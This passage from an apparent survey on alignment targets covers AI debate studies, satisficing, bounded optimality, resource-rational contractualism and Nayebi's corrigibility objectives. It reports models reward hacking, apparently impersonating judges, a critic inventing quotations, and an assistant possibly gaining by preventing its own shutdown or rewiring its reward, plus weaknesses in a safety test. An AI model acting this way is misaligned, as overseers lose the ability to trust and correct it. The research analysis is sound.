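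*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy on a specific question from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, made no significant difference. Groups that combined their verdicts by weighted voting reached 65.3 per cent.

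Results for AI judges were less consistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges did much worse when a single adviser argued for a false claim about Covid or the climate. Debate made them harder to mislead, but the order of the speakers could affect their verdict.

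Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models tested. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

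Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. In the theorem, a judge can decide problems far beyond NP only because the debate has many rounds, so these gains are evidence that a good critic is useful, but not evidence for the theorem.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the main reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of its answers included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

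The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one, and 77.3 when trained on the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It won almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations, and letting the other side reply made up for only part of the damage. So lying was not always harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues also warn that judges may find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question involves values and has no definite answer. *An alignment safety case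 sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how debate could support an argument that a system is safe, but lists open problems that researchers would have to solve to make that argument convincing.

### What debate leaves to people

Debate lets people check many more answers, including answers to some of the problems from earlier sections. If a developer wrongly claims to have found a Kemeny ranking, a rival who knows a better one can disprove the claim by presenting it. Two ideal debaters could also settle whether a plan is permissible under utilitarianism, although that problem is PSPACE-complete. Real debaters could do the same only when they can find the better ranking or the winning argument, and finding either may be intractable.

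Debate doesn't settle which standard people should apply. The debaters can establish which ranking agrees with the most pairwise judgements, but not whether a developer should use Kemeny's rule or Borda's. In the hospital example, they might agree that driving the patients away at night would save 95 out of 100. Someone still has to decide whether that counts as a response that works, and if judges disagree, the winner depends on who is judging.

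## Targets defined for agents with limited computing power

Many of the targets discussed so far require a best plan or a best ranking, and if P ≠ NP, no feasible machine can always find one. A developer could instead choose a target that accounts for the machine's limits. The developer would then need to know whether the new target is definite, whether a system can meet it, and how far it falls short of the original ideal.

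### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely look for the best option and instead stop at the first one that reaches a preset "aspiration level". He called this behavior satisficing.

Choosing an option that scores at least k whenever one exists is a definite target, but it can be as hard to meet as choosing the highest-scoring option. A fast program that could tell whether any option reaches a given score could also be used to find the highest score quickly. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, checking ten well-chosen thresholds is enough.

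A machine can always meet the weaker target of taking the first acceptable option it finds within a budget, but the result then depends on the order in which it searches. In the earlier example of four interacting drugs, if 10 units of good is enough, only two prescriptions are acceptable, A, C and D (11 units) and B, C and D (13 units).

A program that tries single drugs, then pairs, then sets of three, in alphabetical order, reaches A, C and D on its thirteenth try. A program that uses reverse alphabetical order reaches B, C and D on its eleventh. With a budget of twelve tries, the first program finds nothing acceptable and needs a default.

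The search order can also be unfair. A housing officer who considers applicants alphabetically and stops at the first acceptable one favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. A developer who adopts this target therefore has to justify the search order and the default as well as the aspiration level.

### Near-optimal scores and different content

Whether an approximation guarantee is enough depends on why the score matters. In the drug example, the score is the benefit to the patient, so a prescription that scores 99 out of 100 is nearly as good as the best one, even if it contains different drugs. In other problems, a high score matters only as evidence that the answer is correct.

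Coherence is a problem of this second sort. In Thagard's model of belief, links between claims can have different weights, and the most coherent view satisfies links with the greatest total weight. Finding that view is NP-hard, so in 1998 Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt described approximation algorithms, one of which guarantees about 88 per cent of the highest possible total.

Many philosophers test moral views in a similar way, by adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together. Suppose someone is considering three claims:

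1. Causing animals pain needs a strong justification.
2. Factory farming is wrong.
3. The taste of meat is a strong justification.

Claim 1 supports claim 2, with a weight of 50. Claim 3 conflicts with claim 2, with a weight of 49. The person is also slightly inclined to accept claim 1, so accepting it adds 1 point. Accepting claims 1 and 2 and rejecting claim 3 scores 100. Rejecting claims 1 and 2 and accepting claim 3 scores 99, because it also satisfies both links. No other combination scores more than 51, so the second-best moral view differs from the best on every claim.

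This happens because a link depends only on whether two verdicts match, and reversing both doesn't change that. So only the person's starting convictions distinguish a view from its opposite.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram objected in 2000 that a set of beliefs can be almost as coherent as the best set but have very different content. In 2012 Iris van Rooij and Todd Wareham called closeness in score "value-approximation" and closeness in content "structure-approximation", and showed that the two are not equivalent. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* argues that when psychologists propose a procedure to explain how people compute coherence, the procedure should compute it exactly.

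Giving more weight to starting convictions would help in this example. If accepting claim 1 added 30 points, the best view would score 129 and its opposite 99. That is 77 per cent of the best score, so an 88 per cent guarantee would rule it out. But mistaken convictions would then be harder to correct through coherence, and correcting them is one of the main reasons to seek coherence.

### The best program for a given machine

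In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian propose a target for programs instead of actions. An agent can't always take the best action, because finding it takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10^50 times too long. Choosing the best calculation to perform before each move doesn't solve the problem, because making that choice also takes time.

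They call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here E is a set of possible environments with a probability for each, and V is the average value of what happens when the machine runs program l in them. "Argmax" means the program with the highest V. Such a program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold at most 2^67,108,864 programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at chess under tournament rules.

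Their main example is a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. It has to finish with each letter before the next one arrives, and the arrival time isn't known in advance. It runs one or more reading programs in turn, and when the next letter arrives, it uses the most accurate result it has. In a small example of theirs that fits this machine, a fast program takes 2 seconds and is worth 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds.

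| Programs run, in order | Average value |
|---|---|
| Fast | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.21 |
| Fast, medium | 0.25 |
| Fast, slow | 0.21 |

If the machine runs the fast program and then the medium one, it has no result for the first 2 seconds, a result worth 0.2 for the next 5, and one worth 0.5 for the last 3. The average value over the 10 seconds is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. No sequence does better, though running the medium program alone does equally well. The most accurate program does worse because it usually runs out of time.

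In a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, the best sequence achieved about 7 per cent more per second than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

Bounded optimality is well defined, and by construction some program achieves it, but finding that program is difficult. Russell and Subramanian give polynomial-time methods for the sorting machine when arrival times follow certain simple patterns. For arbitrary patterns, John Binder showed that a designer who can learn about the pattern only by querying it needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Other environments are harder still, such as a single patient who could take any combination of 100 interacting drugs. The best program for that patient just prints the best prescription, so a designer who could always find the best program quickly could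 also quickly solve the problem of choosing the best subset of interacting items, which is NP-hard.

The designer must therefore do the hard computation instead of the agent. This helps when many users share the result, because the designer does the work only once. But a developer will rarely be able to show that a trained model is the best program for its hardware, though they can run two programs and estimate which gets better results.

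Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker target. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some fixed k, it would do at least as well on a machine k times faster as any rival does on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. A single program can meet this target whatever the deadline by running, in turn, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the small example, this means running the fast program twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times faster, the slow program finishes after 2.75 seconds and the average value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence on the original machine.

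Stenseke's idea of "the best this agent could do", discussed earlier with the moral tractability thesis, is close to bounded optimality applied to ethics. If it is used as an alignment target, any flaws in V and E become flaws in the target. Someone still has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and a program that is best on average for one mix of situations may do terribly in another. The program may also be hard to inspect, since Russell and Subramanian expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane".

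### Moral regret on a fixed budget

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, define a limited agent's moral regret as the long-run value of the best possible course of action minus the long-run value of the one it chose. An agent with a fixed amount of computation has to decide how many people and relationships to represent separately, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which they call depth. In their simplest model of the computation required, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth the agent can reach.

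In the example, a social network has two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two groups. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. The table shows the value of each policy, which is higher when users are less polarised.

| Steps the moderator looks ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
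| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three, because the resentment this causes takes time to build up. The regret is about 0.32. A moderator who looks further ahead but treats the extremists and the connector as a single group has the same regret, because they cannot sanction only the extremists.

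Calculating an agent's regret requires the value of the ideal choice, which may be intractable to find. A developer can compare two agents' regret without knowing that value, because it is the same for both and cancels out. The developer only needs to know which agent's choices lead to better results, though estimating results in the distant future can itself be hard.

Kanwal and colleagues keep their model of the trade-off between breadth and depth simple by leaving out the computation needed to search through possible plans, which they note can be exponential. An agent that can represent 100 interacting options may therefore still be unable to find the best combination.

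They also suggest that moral theories are strategies suited to different amounts of computing power. In their model, utilitarians represent many people, contractualists consider a few people in depth, and virtue ethicists rely on trained habits. Differences in computing power can explain only some moral disagreement, because their utilitarian maximises total well-being while their contractualist maximises the well-being of whoever fares worst. If one policy gives two people 10 and 0 and another gives them 4 each, the utilitarian prefers the first and the contractualist the second, however much computing power they have.

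### Counting the cost of thinking

Psychologists use a related standard to explain human thought. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) treats thought as the optimal use of limited computational resources. On this view, a good way of deciding is one that gets the best results after subtracting the value of the time and computation it uses. If comparing every jam in the shop would save a shopper 50p but take £1 worth of time, the shopper should pick a familiar jar.

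One objection is that taking into account the computation used in deciding makes the problem harder, because choosing the best method of deciding also takes computation, and so does choosing how to choose. According to Rich and colleagues, defenders of the approach respond by proposing a further heuristic that selects heuristics. But that heuristic also needs an origin, so their objection about evolution applies to it too. By contrast, they find that classical agents, which always maximise expected utility, are tractable to evolve. This is plausible because an exhaustive search is simple to specify, even though nobody could run it.

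Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) avoid the regress differently. They use bounded optimality to predict behaviour, and the theorist does the optimising rather than the agent. This works for a scientist studying a simple task, who has time to search for the best program. It helps less with building a general-purpose AI system, because the developer has to find a program that works well in millions of unfamiliar situations.

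### Approximating an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies resource-rationality to contractualism, the moral view that people should act in ways that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. One definition of the ideal agreement, from the mathematician John Nash, is the arrangement with the largest product of everyone's gains, where each person's gain is how much better off they are than with no agreement.

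Finding this arrangement can be intractable. Suppose two heirs with identical tastes are dividing items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The best division gives one heir the first two items and the other heir the rest, so the product of their totals is 15 × 15 = 225. With many items, the problem is NP-hard, because it includes deciding whether an equal split exists. But handing out the items from most to least valuable, always to whichever heir has less so far, gives totals of 17 and 13 and a product of 221, so the hardness matters little here. In practice, finding out what people want and getting them to negotiate is usually harder than computing the division.

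Levine and colleagues therefore want AI systems to choose from a range of methods that need less computation. The methods differ in how the system reaches an agreement and what the agreement covers.

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The system simulates it | The system reuses a past result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | The people affected meet | Model each person and predict the bargain | Follow a precedent |
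| How much weight each person's welfare gets | A health authority sets priorities | Infer what weights people would accept | Use stored weights |
| A general rule | A legislature passes a law | Ask what would happen if everyone did this | Apply a stored rule |

The system should pick the method with the highest score, which is the expected product of people's gains minus a penalty for the computation it uses. Suppose a stored rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3 with a penalty of 1, while a simulated negotiation gives them gains of 4 and 3 with a penalty of 5. The rule scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the negotiation scores 12 − 5 = 7, so the system should simulate the negotiation.

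This formula has the flaw that its recommendation can depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. If the first person's gains are measured in units twice as large, they become 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. The rule now scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the negotiation scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the system should apply the rule instead of negotiating. Nash's own solution doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies every product by the same factor. Taking the logarithm of the product before subtracting the cost would also avoid it. Levine and colleagues present their formula as one of several possible versions.

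They tested the general idea by giving four language models 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. In half the dilemmas, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, it would slightly benefit the rule-breaker alone.

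When told to follow rules, the models wrote short answers but did badly on the first kind of case. When told to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly every answer right but wrote the most text. A prompt to choose between the two methods gave results in between, and it helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves using the contractualist ideal, so the results show that models can follow contractualist reasoning when told to, but don't show that this reasoning gives the right answers.

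A predicted agreement also has less authority than a real one. Levine and colleagues give the example of a New Year's Eve party that breaks a town's 10 p.m. noise rule with every neighbour's consent. A system that only predicts their consent may be wrong about a neighbour who works an early shift. A fixed rule protects that neighbour, but it sometimes stops a party that nobody minds.

### A short list of safety objectives

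Nayebi responds to the lower bounds on agreement by proposing a small set of widely accepted objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes such a set for corrigibility. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible agent as one that shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent or cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

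In Nayebi's model, an assistant can act at once, propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, or switch itself off. It has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The objectives' weights are far enough apart that success on a lower objective can never make up for failure on a higher one. For example, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Suppose that objectives 1 and 3 score either 1 or −1, objective 4 scores 0 or −1, and objective 5 scores between −1 and 1. Waiting never disables the switch, so objective 2 then scores 0. An assistant that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. One that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, causes side effects and fails at its task, so waiting always scores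 higher.

The gaps between the weights have to be larger if the assistant must also avoid minor side effects. If the smallest side effect scores −0.01 instead of −1, the fourth weight must be more than 200 times the fifth, and the first three weights must rise too.

Nayebi proves that an assistant maximising this total over a single round is corrigible. If the assistant has learned the objectives imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error. With the weights above, the probability is at most about 2.3 per cent for a combined error of 0.01.

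### Guarantees over many rounds

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because the assistant may accept a penalty now to earn more later. For instance, it earns the reward for waiting only while it is switched on, so it could gain by preventing a shutdown. Nayebi's theorem rules this out by requiring the penalty for a violation to exceed anything the assistant could gain afterwards. This requirement limits the discount factor, which is the value of next round's reward as a fraction of this round's.

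Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discount factors below 1/3. This bound seems too high, because the argument raises one weight at a time, but raising the fourth weight also forces up the three above it. Together, the conditions require a factor below 1/11. For higher factors, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But capping every round's reward also limits the penalty for disobedience, so a cap can't satisfy the condition when the factor is 1/2 or more.

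The upper bound on the probability of a violation also grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 1/11, it is about 2.6 billion times higher for ten rounds than for one. An assistant that gives more weight to the future might still be corrigible, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Nayebi motivates the five objectives with a proof that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility if the assistant can rewire its own reward to a higher constant value. But the weighted total of the five objectives is also a single reward, so the same problem arises if the assistant can rewire that total. The theorem for many rounds rules this out by assuming a fixed limit on each round's reward.

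An attacker might also alter the assistant. Nayebi proves that, as with programs in general, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is easier, and Nayebi proposes doing this by simulating the agent many times and counting violations.

Nayebi defines "safe" as having no chance of a violation within those steps, and states that the test decides whether an agent is safe in polynomial time. But the test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so an agent that misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs would usually pass. Deciding whether the chance is exactly zero is coNP-hard (see the section on proving that a system is aligned). Lowering the threshold would catch lower violation rates, but Nayebi adds random noise to each result to protect users' privacy, which greatly increases the number of runs needed.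 Distinguishing a rate of one in a thousand from zero could take about 20 million runs, compared with 3,000 in ordinary random testing.

### What a short list leaves out

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant isn't necessarily beneficial. If a person approves every proposal without thinking, the assistant will ask for permission to do something harmful, get it and go ahead. For the assistant to be beneficial on average, the theorem requires an overseer who stops it whenever acting has a worse expected result than shutting down. For a complicated plan, judging this may be as hard as the prediction problems that the short list was meant to avoid. Since the assistant always waits for approval, someone would have to make this judgement before every action.

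A more basic objection is that these objectives leave out most of ethics. If a landlord asks for help evicting a family unfairly, an assistant that follows them can propose an effective plan, describe it truthfully and carry it out once the landlord approves. Nayebi accepts that corrigibility is an "amoral" target and presents it as a basic layer of safety, not a complete account of what an AI should do.

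Even the basic layer may need more values than its five headings. When Nayebi summarised the proposal online, a reader asked where a rule against killing everyone would fit. Nayebi replied that it could be one of the things the fourth objective protects. The fourth objective is itself a list, and someone has to decide what goes on it. Adding "the family keeps its home" might stop the eviction, but the developer would then have to say when an eviction is fair, and whether the landlord's approval should still come first.
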